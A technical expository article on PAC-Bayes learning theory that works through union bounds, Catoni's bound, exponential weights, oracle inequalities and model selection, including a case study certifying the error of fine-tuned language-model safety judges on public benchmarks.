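# Choosing among PAC-Bayes posteriors: exponential weights, oracle inequalities and the cost of a data-dependent choice

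## What is being chosen and how the guarantees are stated

PAC-Bayes theory is the branch of statistical learning theory that deals with randomised predictors. A learner starts with a probability distribution over predictors, the prior, and uses data to move to a second distribution, the posterior, which puts more weight on predictors that did well. The theory bounds the posterior's error on new data, even if the prior was a poor guess. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" means that the guarantee can fail with a small probability that the learner sets in advance. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester started the subject in the late 1990s, and Olivier Catoni later proved the first results that compare a posterior with the best one available.

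Learners often end up with several posteriors, one for each model family, prior and setting of the training procedure. They then have to pick one or combine them, usually by looking at data again. The candidate with the lowest loss on a finite sample ranks first partly by luck, so its loss on that sample tends to understate its loss on new examples. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If enough poor archers try, one will probably hit the bullseye.

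### Fifty candidates and three kinds of output

Suppose a learner has n = 10,000 labelled examples, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. It trains M = 50 candidate posteriors, ρ_1 to ρ_50, on 8,000 of them and holds out the other m = 2,000. Losses lie between 0 and 1. The required confidence is 95%, so the allowed failure probability is δ = 0.05.

The risk R(θ) of a predictor θ is its expected loss on a new example and cannot be observed. The empirical risk r(θ) is its average loss on a given sample. For a distribution ρ over predictors, R(ρ) and r(ρ) are the averages of R(θ) and r(θ) over draws of θ from ρ, and R(ρ) is called the Gibbs risk. Excess risk is the risk of the learner's output minus the risk of a stated reference, such as the best of the 50 candidates.

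A prior π, in this theory, is any distribution that does not depend on the data in the bound. It need not express anybody's beliefs. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a posterior has moved from it:

KL(ρ‖π) = average over θ drawn from ρ of log( ρ(θ)/π(θ) ),

with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when ρ puts weight where π puts none. If π is uniform over M predictors and ρ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is log M. If ρ spreads its weight evenly over k of them, it falls to log(M/k).

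McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, distinguishes selecting a model, drawing one at random and averaging several, and the same options exist for posteriors. The learner can choose one candidate, ρ_j, and draw a fresh predictor from it for every prediction, so its long-run loss is the Gibbs risk R(ρ_j). It can instead draw a single predictor and keep it. A guarantee must then bound the risk of that particular predictor, allowing for an unlucky draw as well as an unlucky sample. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) describes such single-draw bounds as the hardest kind to obtain. The learner can also average predictions, within one posterior or across all 50.

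When the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared loss is, Jensen's inequality implies that the risk of the average prediction is at most the Gibbs risk. For squared loss, the difference between the two risks equals the variance of the predictions under the posterior, averaged over inputs. Classification error is not convex, and the general guarantee is weaker. A weighted majority vote errs only where predictors with at least half the total weight err, so its error is at most twice the Gibbs risk. In practice the vote usually does better than a random draw, but in 2003 McAllester still listed proving a better guarantee for it as an open problem.

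### From one candidate to fifty

Suppose first that the learner settles on one candidate before it opens the held-out data. The average loss of ρ_j on a single example is a number in [0, C], with C = 1 here, so the candidate behaves like one ordinary predictor, and its held-out loss is an average of m independent terms. Hoeffding's inequality says that such an average falls short of its expectation by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²/C²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

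R(ρ_j) ≤ held-out loss of ρ_j + C √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With 2,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.027.

That margin does not cover a candidate that the learner picked *because* of its held-out loss. The standard repair is to make all 50 guarantees hold together, so that whichever candidate wins, its own guarantee is among them. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several guarantees fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. The learner can therefore split δ into shares δp(j), where the p(j) are non-negative and sum to at most 1, and give candidate j a guarantee that fails with probability at most δp(j). The shares add up to at most δ. Putting δp(j) in place of δ gives, for all candidates at once,

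R(ρ_j) ≤ held-out loss of ρ_j + C √( ( log(1/p(j)) + log(1/δ) ) / (2m) ).

The choice only adds log(1/p(j)) under the square root. With equal shares, this term is log 50 and raises the margin from 0.027 to about 0.042.

Unequal shares let the learner favour candidates it expects to do well. Seldin describes δ as a "confidence budget" to distribute among them. If one candidate receives half the budget and the other 49 divide the rest equally, the favourite's margin is about 0.030 and each of the others has a margin of about 0.044. If the guess about the favourite is wrong, the chosen candidate's margin is only slightly wider than it would be with equal shares. The learner must fix the shares before seeing the held-out losses, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a failure probability that does not depend on the sample.

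The squared margin grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates M because the probability of an error larger than ε falls exponentially in mε². Making each failure M times rarer means increasing the exponent by log M, which adds C² log M/(2m) to the squared margin. Going from 50 candidates to 2,500 raises the margin from 0.042 to 0.052, and a million candidates would need about 0.065.

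The logarithm no longer keeps the margin small once M is exponential in the sample size. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's identity number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees n of them, and its candidates are all 2^(2n) ways of assigning the two answers. Some candidate fits the sample perfectly, yet its expected loss is at least 1/4, because at least half the students are new and its answers for them are only guesses. The margin here exceeds 0.8, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful.

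The union bound has a second weakness, which is more relevant to 50 posteriors trained on the same 8,000 examples. Similar candidates tend to fail on the same samples, but the bound adds up their failure probabilities as if these failures never overlapped. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, calls the union bound crude for this reason and presents PAC-Bayes bounds as its continuous version, in which the KL divergence replaces log(1/p(j)).

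### Catoni's bound and its proof

The version of the bound used here is the one in Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, which goes back to an early preprint by Catoni. Fix a prior π and a number λ > 0 before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, simultaneously for every distribution ρ over predictors,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + λC²/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ) / λ.

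Here n is the number of examples used to compute r. In the running example, n is 8,000 for a bound computed on the training sample and 2,000 for one computed on the held-out sample. The proof has four steps.

1. *Exponential moment.* For one fixed predictor θ, Hoeffding's inequality in its exponential form bounds the expectation, over samples, of exp( λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) ) by exp( λ²C²/(8n) ).

2. *Integration over the prior.* This holds for each θ, so it also holds on average over θ drawn from π. Because π does not depend on the sample, the two averages can trade places, with the one over π now inside the one over samples.

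3. *The Donsker-Varadhan formula.* For any bounded function h of the predictor, the logarithm of the π-average of exp(h) equals the largest value, over all distributions ρ, of (ρ-average of h) − KL(ρ‖π). To see this, let π_h be the distribution that reweights π in proportion to exp(h). Writing out the definition gives KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − (ρ-average of h) + log(π-average of exp(h)). The left side is never negative, and it is zero exactly when ρ = π_h. Taking h = λ(R − r) turns the second step into the statement that exp(A) has expectation at most 1, where A is the largest value over ρ of λ(R(ρ) − r(ρ)) − KL(ρ‖π) − λ²C²/(8n).

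4. *Markov's inequality.* A non-negative quantity with expectation at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So A ≤ log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, and dividing by λ gives the bound.

The third step is the most important because the maximum over ρ is inside the expectation over samples. The inequality therefore holds for every posterior at once, including one the learner chose after seeing the data.

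As λ increases, one error term shrinks and the other grows. Suppose a candidate has training loss 0.10 and a KL divergence of 50 from its prior. On 8,000 examples, λ = 1,000 gives a margin of 0.069, λ = 4,000 gives 0.076, and the best value, about 1,840, gives 0.058. This best value depends on the divergence, and so on the data, but the theorem requires λ to be fixed in advance. Another union bound, over a grid of λ values, allows a data-dependent choice and makes the margin slightly larger. For classification error, Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) reduces the margin by using the exact exponential moment of a coin flip instead of Hoeffding's approximation in the first step above. In this example, that lowers the upper bound on the Gibbs risk from about 0.158 to 0.142, with λ still about 1,840.

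For a fixed λ, which posterior makes the right-hand side smallest? Only r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ depends on ρ, and the identity in the third step, now with h = −λr, settles the matter. The minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, which weights each predictor in proportion to

π(θ) exp( −λ r(θ) ).

These are the exponential weights, which define the Gibbs posterior. For any other posterior ρ, the bound is larger by exactly the KL divergence of ρ from the Gibbs posterior, divided by λ. The parameter λ is usually called the inverse temperature, and the temperature T is the sample size divided by λ. A high temperature keeps the weights close to the prior, and a low one concentrates them on the predictors with the lowest loss.

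The same formulas apply to the choice among the 50 candidates, with the candidates as the predictors and the 2,000 held-out examples as the sample. Under a uniform prior, putting all the weight on one candidate gives a divergence of log 50, and λ = √(8m log(M/δ))/C, about 332, minimises the bound. (Alquier prints the logarithm in the denominator by mistake.) The margin is again 0.042, so Catoni's bound for a single candidate equals the union bound. With this λ, a candidate whose held-out loss is 0.10 gets about 28 times the weight of one at 0.11. Catoni's bound improves on the union bound when several candidates are nearly tied and the learner spreads its weight among them. If it spreads the weight evenly over ten, the divergence drops from log 50 to log 5, and the margin at the same λ drops to 0.035.

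If each candidate instead has its own prior π_j and the learner wants Catoni's bound to hold for all of them, it splits δ as before. The numerator for candidate j becomes KL(ρ_j‖π_j) + log(1/p(j)) + log(1/δ).

### Certificates, oracle inequalities and averages over samples

Everything on the right-hand side of Catoni's bound is known once the data are observed. Such a bound is a certificate, which lets the learner report with 95% confidence that its risk is below, say, 0.142. A certificate does not show whether a different choice would have done much better. An oracle inequality addresses this by comparing the output with the best candidate, which only an oracle could identify. The inequality is sharp if the best candidate's risk is multiplied by exactly 1. The right-hand side of an oracle inequality cannot be computed because it contains unknown risks. McAllester makes this point about Andrew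 Barron's 1991 oracle inequality and adds that a certificate remains valid even when the learner has searched only some of the candidates.

One can get an oracle inequality from two certificates. Catoni's bound has a mirror image, with the same proof, that bounds r(ρ) by R(ρ) plus the same error terms. Give each of the two a failure probability of δ/2 and substitute one into the other. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Gibbs posterior then has risk at most the smallest value over ρ of

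R(ρ) + λC²/(4n) + 2( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/δ) ) / λ.

This is sharp, but both error terms have doubled.

A guarantee can also hold on average over the samples the learner might have received. Using Jensen's inequality instead of Markov's in the last step of the proof removes log(1/δ). The expected risk of the Gibbs posterior is then at most the smallest value over ρ of R(ρ) + λC²/(8n) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ. For exponential weights over the 50 candidates, with the best λ for each bound, the risk exceeds that of the best candidate by at most 0.031 in expectation and at most 0.087 with 95% confidence.

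The smaller number gives a weaker guarantee because it bounds only an average over samples. A learner has one sample, and the result on it can be bad even when the average is good. Catoni calls it "a hazardous business" to select estimators by bounds that hold only in expectation, because one random quantity can have a smaller mean than another and still be larger most of the time. Markov's inequality converts a bound on a mean into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, but it multiplies the bound by 1/δ, which is 20 here, and it applies only to nonnegative quantities.

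Excess risk can be negative when the learner averages predictions, since an average may beat every candidate in it. For squared loss, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, proved that averaging M predictors with exponential weights has expected excess risk at most T log M/(n+1), the best possible order, provided T is a large enough constant. Yet an earlier theorem of Guillaume Lecué and Shahar Mendelson shows that for such T there are problems on which the same average does worse than that order with at least some constant probability. On those problems, the average must therefore beat the best candidate on other samples by enough to keep the expected excess risk within the bound.

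### The Bernstein condition

In Catoni's bound and the oracle inequalities derived from it above, the error terms shrink like 1/√n at best. An error term that shrinks faster, as T log M/(n+1) does, has a fast rate. That one relies on squared loss and on averaging predictions; for a Gibbs posterior, the usual route to a fast rate is an assumption about how losses vary. Let θ⋆ be the predictor with the lowest risk in the set. The Bernstein condition holds with constant K and exponent β between 0 and 1 if, for every θ in the set,

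E[ (loss of θ − loss of θ⋆)² ] ≤ K ( R(θ) − R(θ⋆) )^β.

In words, a predictor that is nearly as good as the best one must have nearly the same loss on most examples. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) writes the exponent as κ, while Alquier writes it as 1/κ.

A rough calculation shows how β affects the rate. Let x be the excess risk of θ. On n examples, the difference between the empirical risks of θ and θ⋆ has a sampling error of about √(Kx^β/n), so we cannot reliably distinguish θ from θ⋆ until x is larger than that. Setting x equal to this error and solving gives (K/n)^(1/(2−β)). *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) gives the same rate under the condition, up to constants and the complexity of the set. With K = 1 and 2,000 examples, the rate is about 0.022 for β = 0, 0.006 for β =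 1/2 and 0.0005 for β = 1. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) notes that bounded losses always satisfy the condition with β = 0, so for them this case adds no assumption and gives no faster rate.

Classification without noise is the simplest case with β = 1. If θ⋆ never errs, the squared difference in 0-1 loss equals the loss of θ, so the condition holds with K = 1. The margin condition of Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov allows some noise. Suppose the probability of label 1, given the input, always differs from 1/2 by at least τ, and θ⋆ is the best possible classifier. The excess risk of θ is then at least 2τ times the probability that θ and θ⋆ disagree, so the condition holds with β = 1 and K = 1/(2τ).

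Fast rates of this kind are stated as oracle inequalities. The standard proof uses the difference between the losses of θ and θ⋆. Alquier points out that the result is not a certificate, because θ⋆ is unknown.

For a learner choosing among 50 posteriors, the condition constrains the candidates as much as the data. Two candidates that tie for the lowest risk but err on different examples violate it for every β above 0. A near-tie is almost as bad. Suppose the best two classifiers differ in risk by 0.001, but on 5% of examples one errs and the other does not. The condition with β = 1 then needs K of at least 50, which makes K/m at least 0.025, slightly worse than the 0.022 obtained without any assumption.

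## Choosing the smallest bound on the training sample

The learner trained its 50 candidates on 8,000 examples, and it can use the same examples to compute a certificate for each candidate. It can then choose the candidate with the lowest certificate without using the held-out data. It could also add the 2,000 held-out examples to the training set, but n stays at 8,000 below so that the results can be compared with those above.

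### Which choices are free

Catoni's bound holds for every posterior at once, provided the learner fixed the prior π and λ in advance. If all 50 candidates share one π and one λ, the learner can choose the one with the smallest right-hand side without correcting the guarantee. The candidates might be 50 training runs of one network with different learning rates and stopping times. Even 50,000 runs would require no correction, because the bound's penalty for each candidate, KL(ρ_j‖π), depends on how far that candidate has moved from the prior, not on the number of candidates.

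The prior π, by contrast, cannot be chosen after seeing the sample, because the second step of the proof needs a π that does not depend on it. A learner that could choose π afterwards would set it equal to ρ_j. The divergence would then be zero, and with a suitable λ the formula would give the training loss plus 0.014. A predictor that had memorised its 8,000 training examples and guessed on all others would have zero training loss, so the formula would wrongly put its error below 1.4%.

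The same goes for λ. For each fixed λ, the bound fails on a set of samples with probability at most δ, but this set depends on λ. If a learner chooses the λ that gives the smallest bound on the training sample, the bound can fail on a sample in any of these sets, so the probability of failure can exceed δ.

### One prior made from fifty

Candidates from different model families usually need different priors. Confidence splitting, with shares δp(j), is one way to handle this. The alternative is to combine the priors into one,

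π = p(1)π_1 + … + p(50)π_50,

and to apply Catoni's bound once, with all of δ. No term in this sum is negative, so π(θ) is at least p(j)π_j(θ) for every predictor θ. Hence log(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) is at most log(ρ(θ)/π_j(θ)) + log(1/p(j)), and averaging over θ drawn from ρ gives

KL(ρ‖π) ≤ KL(ρ‖π_j) + log(1/p(j)).

The mixture therefore adds at most log(1/p(j)), the same amount as confidence splitting. Alquier treats the case of models with no predictors in common, where the inequality is an equality. If the priors overlap, the mixture adds less. With 50 identical priors it adds nothing, while confidence splitting still adds log 50. This improvement can be hard to obtain in practice because the divergence from a mixture of, say, Gaussian priors has no simple formula, so learners often use the upper bound instead.

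For the earlier candidate, with training loss 0.10 and a divergence of 50 from its own prior, choosing among 50 priors adds log 50 to a numerator of 53. With the best λ in each case, this raises the margin from 0.058 to 0.060. The same log 50 raised the held-out margin more, from 0.027 to 0.042, because the numerator there was only 3.

The mixture prior leads to a simple procedure, which Alquier sets out for a fixed λ. Build the Gibbs posterior for each model, then select the model with the smallest value of r(ρ_j) + ( KL(ρ_j‖π_j) + log(1/p(j)) )/λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected posterior has risk at most the smallest value, over all models j and all posteriors ρ on model j, of

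r(ρ) + λC²/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π_j) + log(1/p(j)) + log(1/δ) ) / λ.

(Alquier's last display leaves out the second term, which is the same for every model and so does not affect the selection.)

### When the lowest bound is the highest marginal likelihood

For Gibbs posteriors, the criterion has a closed form. By the Donsker-Varadhan formula with h = −λr, the smallest possible value of r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π_j)/λ is −(1/λ) log Z_j, where Z_j is the average of exp(−λr(θ)) over θ drawn from π_j. If the shares p(j) are equal, the model with the largest Z_j therefore has the lowest bound.

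Suppose that each predictor assigns probabilities to labels and that its loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. Then exp(−nr(θ)) is the joint probability that θ gave to all the labels in the sample, and if λ = n, Z_j is the average of that probability over the prior. Bayesian statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood, or evidence, of model j, and choosing the model with the most evidence is a standard Bayesian method. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) concluded in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that, under a uniform prior over the models, this method selects the same model as choosing the smallest bound.

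One illustration fits polynomials of degree one to seven to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The evidence was highest for degree three. The divergence from the prior grew with the degree, while the training loss fell sharply from degree two to three and only slightly after that. On 1,000 fresh points, the loss tended to rise beyond degree four.

Selecting one of L models adds a log L term to this bound. Averaging over the models replaces the largest Z_j with the sum of all the Z_j, so the bound for averaging is always smaller. Germain and colleagues take this as support for the Bayesian preference for averaging. This support is slight, because the two bounds differ by at most (log L)/n, which is 0.0005 for 50 models and 8,000 examples.

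The requirement λ = n is a bigger problem. In Catoni's bound, the term λC²/(8n) then equals C²/8, or 0.125 for losses in [0,1], regardless of n. The log-likelihood loss has no upper limit in general, so Germain and colleagues proved a bound that instead makes an assumption about the tails of the loss, but this bound also includes a constant. In their regression example with 20 inputs, the constant was about 0.14. It is the same for every model and doesn't change their ranking, so the method can choose a good model but give a loose bound on its loss. With λ = √n the constant shrinks as n grows, but in the same example that bound was good only from about 100,000 examples, and the ordinary Bayesian posterior no longer minimises it. All of these bounds also concern the log-likelihood loss, and the model with the most evidence may not make the fewest classification errors.

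### Choosing λ

A grid of L values, fixed in advance, lets the learner set λ last and adds log L to the numerator. Alquier compares the grid 1, 2, …, n, which costs log n, with the powers of e up to n, which cost only about log log n. The second grid is cheaper but coarser, and at this sample size the coarseness matters. These are the margins for the candidate with divergence 50:

| How the learner sets λ | Added to the numerator | Margin |
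|---|---|---|
| Best value, known in advance | 0 | 0.058 |
| Powers of 2 (13 values) | 2.6 | 0.059 |
| 1, 2, …, 8,000 | 9.0 | 0.062 |
| Powers of e (9 values) | 2.2 | 0.065 |

The powers of 2 do well here partly because 2,048 happens to be near the best value. At worst, their spacing widens the margin by 6%, compared with 13% for the powers of e. The penalties for separate choices add up, so choosing among 50 priors and 13 values of λ carries a penalty of log 650, or 6.5, and gives a margin of 0.061.

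Other bounds contain no λ, or hold for every λ at once. McAllester's is the oldest. In the form Alquier gives, it adds (5/2) log n + 8 to the numerator, and the margin in the example comes to 0.072. A bound that goes back to Matthias Seeger and John Langford is much tighter. Write kl(q‖p) for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. For losses in [0,1], with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ρ at once,

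kl( r(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + log( (2 + √(2n))/δ ) ) / n.

The certificate is the largest value of R(ρ) that satisfies this. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, show that minimising a version of Catoni's 2007 bound that holds for all positive λ simultaneously gives the same certificate. They stress that the minimisation needs no union bound. That is right, but the theorem adds its own term, log(2 + √(2n)), to the numerator. For n = 8,000 this term is 4.9, about as much as a union bound over a grid of 128 values would add. The certificate in the example is 0.140, compared with 0.138 for a learner that had guessed the best λ for Catoni's 2007 bound. (The 0.142 quoted earlier used λ = 1,840, which is not the best value for that bound.) The PAC-Bayes-λ bound, discussed again below with support vector machines, also holds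 for a whole range of λ.

### How close the selected posterior comes to the best one

A low certificate does not show that the learner chose λ well. For this there is a recent oracle inequality by Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*. They study data that arrive in cycles, with dependence inside a cycle but none between cycles. Independent examples are the special case in which every cycle has length one. The learner computes the Gibbs posterior for each of L values of λ and keeps the one with the smallest bound. For independent examples, and for values of λ well below n, their theorem says that its expected risk is at most about the smallest value, over the grid and over all ρ, of

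R(ρ) + 2KL(ρ‖π)/λ + λ/n + log(Lλ_max/λ)/λ + 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest value in the grid. The inequality is sharp, and the last two terms are the price of the choice. If the comparison posterior has a divergence of 50 and the grid has 14 values, halving from 4,000 downwards, they add about 0.004.

The other terms are larger than they need to be for independent data, because Banerjee and Alquier needed constants that also work for long cycles. In this example the total error is 0.24, while the bound in expectation for one well-chosen λ gives 0.056. The result is more useful for its rate. Suppose that, for some d, the prior gives weight of at least order ε^d to predictors within ε of the lowest risk. If the cycle lengths have exponentially small tails, the expected excess risk over the best predictor is then of order √(d log n/n). This is the usual rate for independent data, and achieving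 it does not require knowing d. The guarantee holds on average over samples, so the excess risk on a particular sample can be larger.

### From prior widths to description lengths

A grid can also be used to choose other features of the prior. Neural networks often have a Gaussian prior over their weights, and the divergence then contains the squared distance the weights have moved, divided by twice the prior's variance. This term is large when the prior is narrow, but another term grows as the prior widens, so the best width depends on the trained weights. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy put the variance on an infinite geometric grid and gave its j-th value a share of δ proportional to 1/j². This adds 2 log j + 0.5 to the divergence in the bound, a small increase for a large network. Alquier credits their paper with non-vacuous bounds for practical neural networks, meaning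 bounds below the trivial value. Later researchers also learned the centre of the prior from part of the sample.

One can avoid distances between weights altogether and count bits. If the posterior puts all its weight on a single predictor h, its divergence from the prior is log(1/π(h)). Alquier has an example with a small network of 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1. Under a uniform prior, naming one such network takes 1,000,100 bits, and each bit costs log 2, about 0.69. On 10,000 examples the margin is then about 5.9, for an error that cannot exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58.)

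A better prior gives more weight to networks with short descriptions. If no codeword in a code is the beginning of another, then by Kraft's inequality the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1, so these numbers can serve as prior weights. When the posterior puts all its weight on one predictor, its divergence from the prior is at most that predictor's description length in bits times log 2. The learner can use any method to search for a compressible predictor, since the bound holds for all predictors simultaneously, but it must fix the code before it sees the sample.

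### Certifying language-model judges

Lamb and colleagues applied this to safety judges, language models that label a prompt and response pair as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five existing judges, Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion, on four public benchmarks. They used the same examples for training and for the certificate.

Encoding billions of parameters would make any bound too large to be useful, but the original judge existed before the sample did, so it can be part of the decoder and add nothing to the code length. Only the adaptor, the small correction that fine-tuning adds to the frozen weights, has to be encoded. The usual method, LoRA, adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix, and on the largest benchmark the compressed files took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. A much smaller variant, TinyLoRA, can train as little as one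 number per layer and spread it over the layer's weights with fixed random matrices, which the decoder regenerates from a stored seed.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard has 32 layers. Its 32 trained numbers take 64 bits when rounded to 2 bits each. The decoder also needs a scale to turn the rounded values back into weights, and storing one 16-bit scale per layer adds 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues instead use one scale for all layers, which reduces the total to 80 bits, and call the result LoRA-GT.

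The decoder must also know where the description ends. For a file of ℓ bits, their code adds ⌊log₂ ℓ⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ ℓ⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The 80 bits become 91 and the 576 become 592, so the divergences are at most 63 and 410. Consider a judge with a training error of 0.15 on the smallest benchmark, which has 792 examples. By the Seeger-Langford bound its certificate would be about 0.65 with the longer description and 0.34 with the shorter one. (The real files also contain the seed and a few flags, which raises the certificates slightly.)

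If we choose among K configurations, such as different numbers of trained parameters or bits per parameter, the description must also identify the chosen one. This takes ⌈log₂ K⌉ bits, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A mixture prior with equal shares gives the same penalty without the rounding. For fifty candidates, the description needs 6 more bits, or 4.2 in natural units, compared with log 50 = 3.9 for the mixture. On the 792 examples, these bits would raise the certificate of 0.34 by about 0.006.

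Using fewer bits reduces the divergence, but coarse rounding raises the training loss. Lamb and colleagues show that compression improves the certificate whenever λ times the increase in loss is no larger than the drop in divergence, with λ set to its best value for the uncompressed judge. That value grows roughly as the square root of the product of n and the divergence, so each bit saved offsets a smaller increase in loss when the sample is large. Accordingly, 2 bits per parameter gave the lowest certificates on average on the two small benchmarks, and 4 bits did so on the two large ones.

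### Certificates and test errors

The table gives the range over the five judges for classification error, with δ = 0.05. For each judge, the LoRA-GT columns show the configuration with the lowest certificate.

| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 |
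| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 |

On BeaverTails the certificates are within 0.02 of the test errors, which is very tight for a bound computed on training data. Even with only 792 examples, the certificate is well below one half. The study also certifies the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, with similar results. LoRA-GT has the lowest certificate in all 40 combinations of five judges, four benchmarks and two losses, while ordinary LoRA's certificate is 1.000 in all of them.

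Yet LoRA also has the lower test loss in all 40. Choosing between the two methods by their certificates would therefore pick the worse judge every time. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as generally slight. It is between 2 and 7 percentage points on BeaverTails but larger on Egida, where the error of the smallest Qwen3Guard rises from 0.087 to 0.168. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, since its rows show the configuration with the lowest test loss, and Egida has only 196 test examples, but neither explains a gap that appears in all 40. LoRA's bound is high because its description is long, which does not mean that it overfits. Minimising an upper bound favours candidates for which the bound happens to be tight.

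### Comparison with held-out bounds

The study's main argument for these certificates is that they leave all the labelled data for training. Its appendix tests this by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and computing the usual bound for a single predictor on the held-out part. With very little held out, the PAC-Bayes certificates were lower, by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bounds became lower once about 10% of the data was held out on these two benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two stayed within 0.03 of each other.

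Holding out ten per cent of Egida removes only 79 examples from training. Suppose a LoRA judge, trained on the rest, makes errors on 10% of those 79. The held-out form of the Seeger-Langford bound, with log(1/δ) as the whole numerator, then certifies a risk below about 0.20. If this judge had been chosen from 50 by their held-out errors, the bound would be about 0.27. Both are well below 0.36, the best PAC-Bayes certificate on that benchmark. Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound ignores complexity and so cannot explain why a judge generalises. But ignoring complexity is an advantage when the goal is to deploy an accurate judge with a good certificate.

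They also selected among nine LoRA-GT configurations of the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard in two ways, by the lowest certificate and by the lowest error on a 10% validation split. The average test error over the four benchmarks was 0.217 with selection by certificate and 0.209 with selection by validation. Nearly all of the difference comes from Egida, where the judge selected by certificate had the shortest description and a test error of 0.204, while the one selected by validation had a longer description and a test error of 0.168. That is a difference of seven errors on 196 test examples, too few to show which rule is better. Selection by certificate gave lower PAC-Bayes certificates on every benchmark (0.394 against 0.568 on Egida), but this was almost inevitable because that rule minimises the certificate. They did not report what a held-out bound would have certified for the judge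 selected by validation.

### What the assumptions exclude

The prior and the original judge must not depend on the sample, though they may draw on other examples of the same kind. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of the judges having been trained on these benchmarks. If the judges were trained on any of the examples, the certificates would not be valid, and this is hard to rule out for public benchmarks. An organisation with private labels can rule it out more easily.

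The examples must also be independent draws from the distribution that the judge will face. That distribution depends on the prompts and on the generator, the model whose responses the judge reads. A new version of the generator, a different system prompt or different sampling settings would change the distribution, and the certificate would no longer apply. The prompts can be adversarial, as in Egida, which consists of jailbreak attempts, but the certificate covers them only in the proportions found in the sample. It does not cover new kinds of attack developed after deployment. Sampling several responses to each prompt would break independence, because errors on the same prompt tend to occur together.

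Egida's responses come from ten different models, and its certificates hold for the mixture but do not carry over to any single model. If each model contributed an equal share, a judge with a risk of 0.36 over the mixture could still be wrong about every response from three of the models.

After such a change, Lamb and colleagues suggest recomputing the certificate on labelled examples from the new distribution, which takes one pass of the existing judge over the new sample. Because the judge does not depend on that sample, the ordinary held-out bound applies, without a term for the judge's description length.

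## Choosing the lowest loss on held-out data

The learner can instead save the 2,000 held-out examples for the final choice. It builds its 50 candidates on the other 8,000, fixes them, then computes the Gibbs loss of each on the held-out examples and picks the one with the lowest loss. Statisticians call this hold-out selection.

Given the first 8,000 examples, each candidate is a fixed distribution over predictors, and its average loss on a new example is a fixed function of that example. This holds even if the learner tried thousands of priors and temperatures on the training data and discarded most of them. *Statistical Symmetry Release for Equivariant Quantum Learning* (2026) makes the same point for quantum learning, where the comparison, after conditioning on the fitting data, depends only on the number of candidates and their risks, regardless of the search that produced them.

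The divergence of each candidate from its own prior therefore does not affect the selection step. A single trained network, whose divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite, gets the same margin of 0.042 as a posterior that is very close to its prior. The learner cannot exactly compute the Gibbs loss of a posterior over neural networks, which is an average over those networks. Before looking at the held-out data, it can instead draw, say, 100 networks from each posterior and use the uniform distribution over those 100 as the candidate.

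The 0.042 gives a certificate for the chosen candidate. An oracle inequality follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to both the chosen candidate and the best one, with half of δ for each. With 95% confidence, their risks then differ by at most 0.074. Under the Bernstein condition, the difference can be much smaller.

### Blanchard and Massart's theorem

The standard result comes from a short comment on another paper, Blanchard and Massart's *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (2006). Take a reference predictor θ⋆ that is at least as good as every candidate, such as the best possible classifier, and suppose that the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and constant K. Then for every ε between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate has excess risk over θ⋆ of at most

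(1+ε)/(1−ε) × (excess risk of the best candidate) + 1/(1−ε) × (K/ε + 1/3) × log(M/δ)/m.

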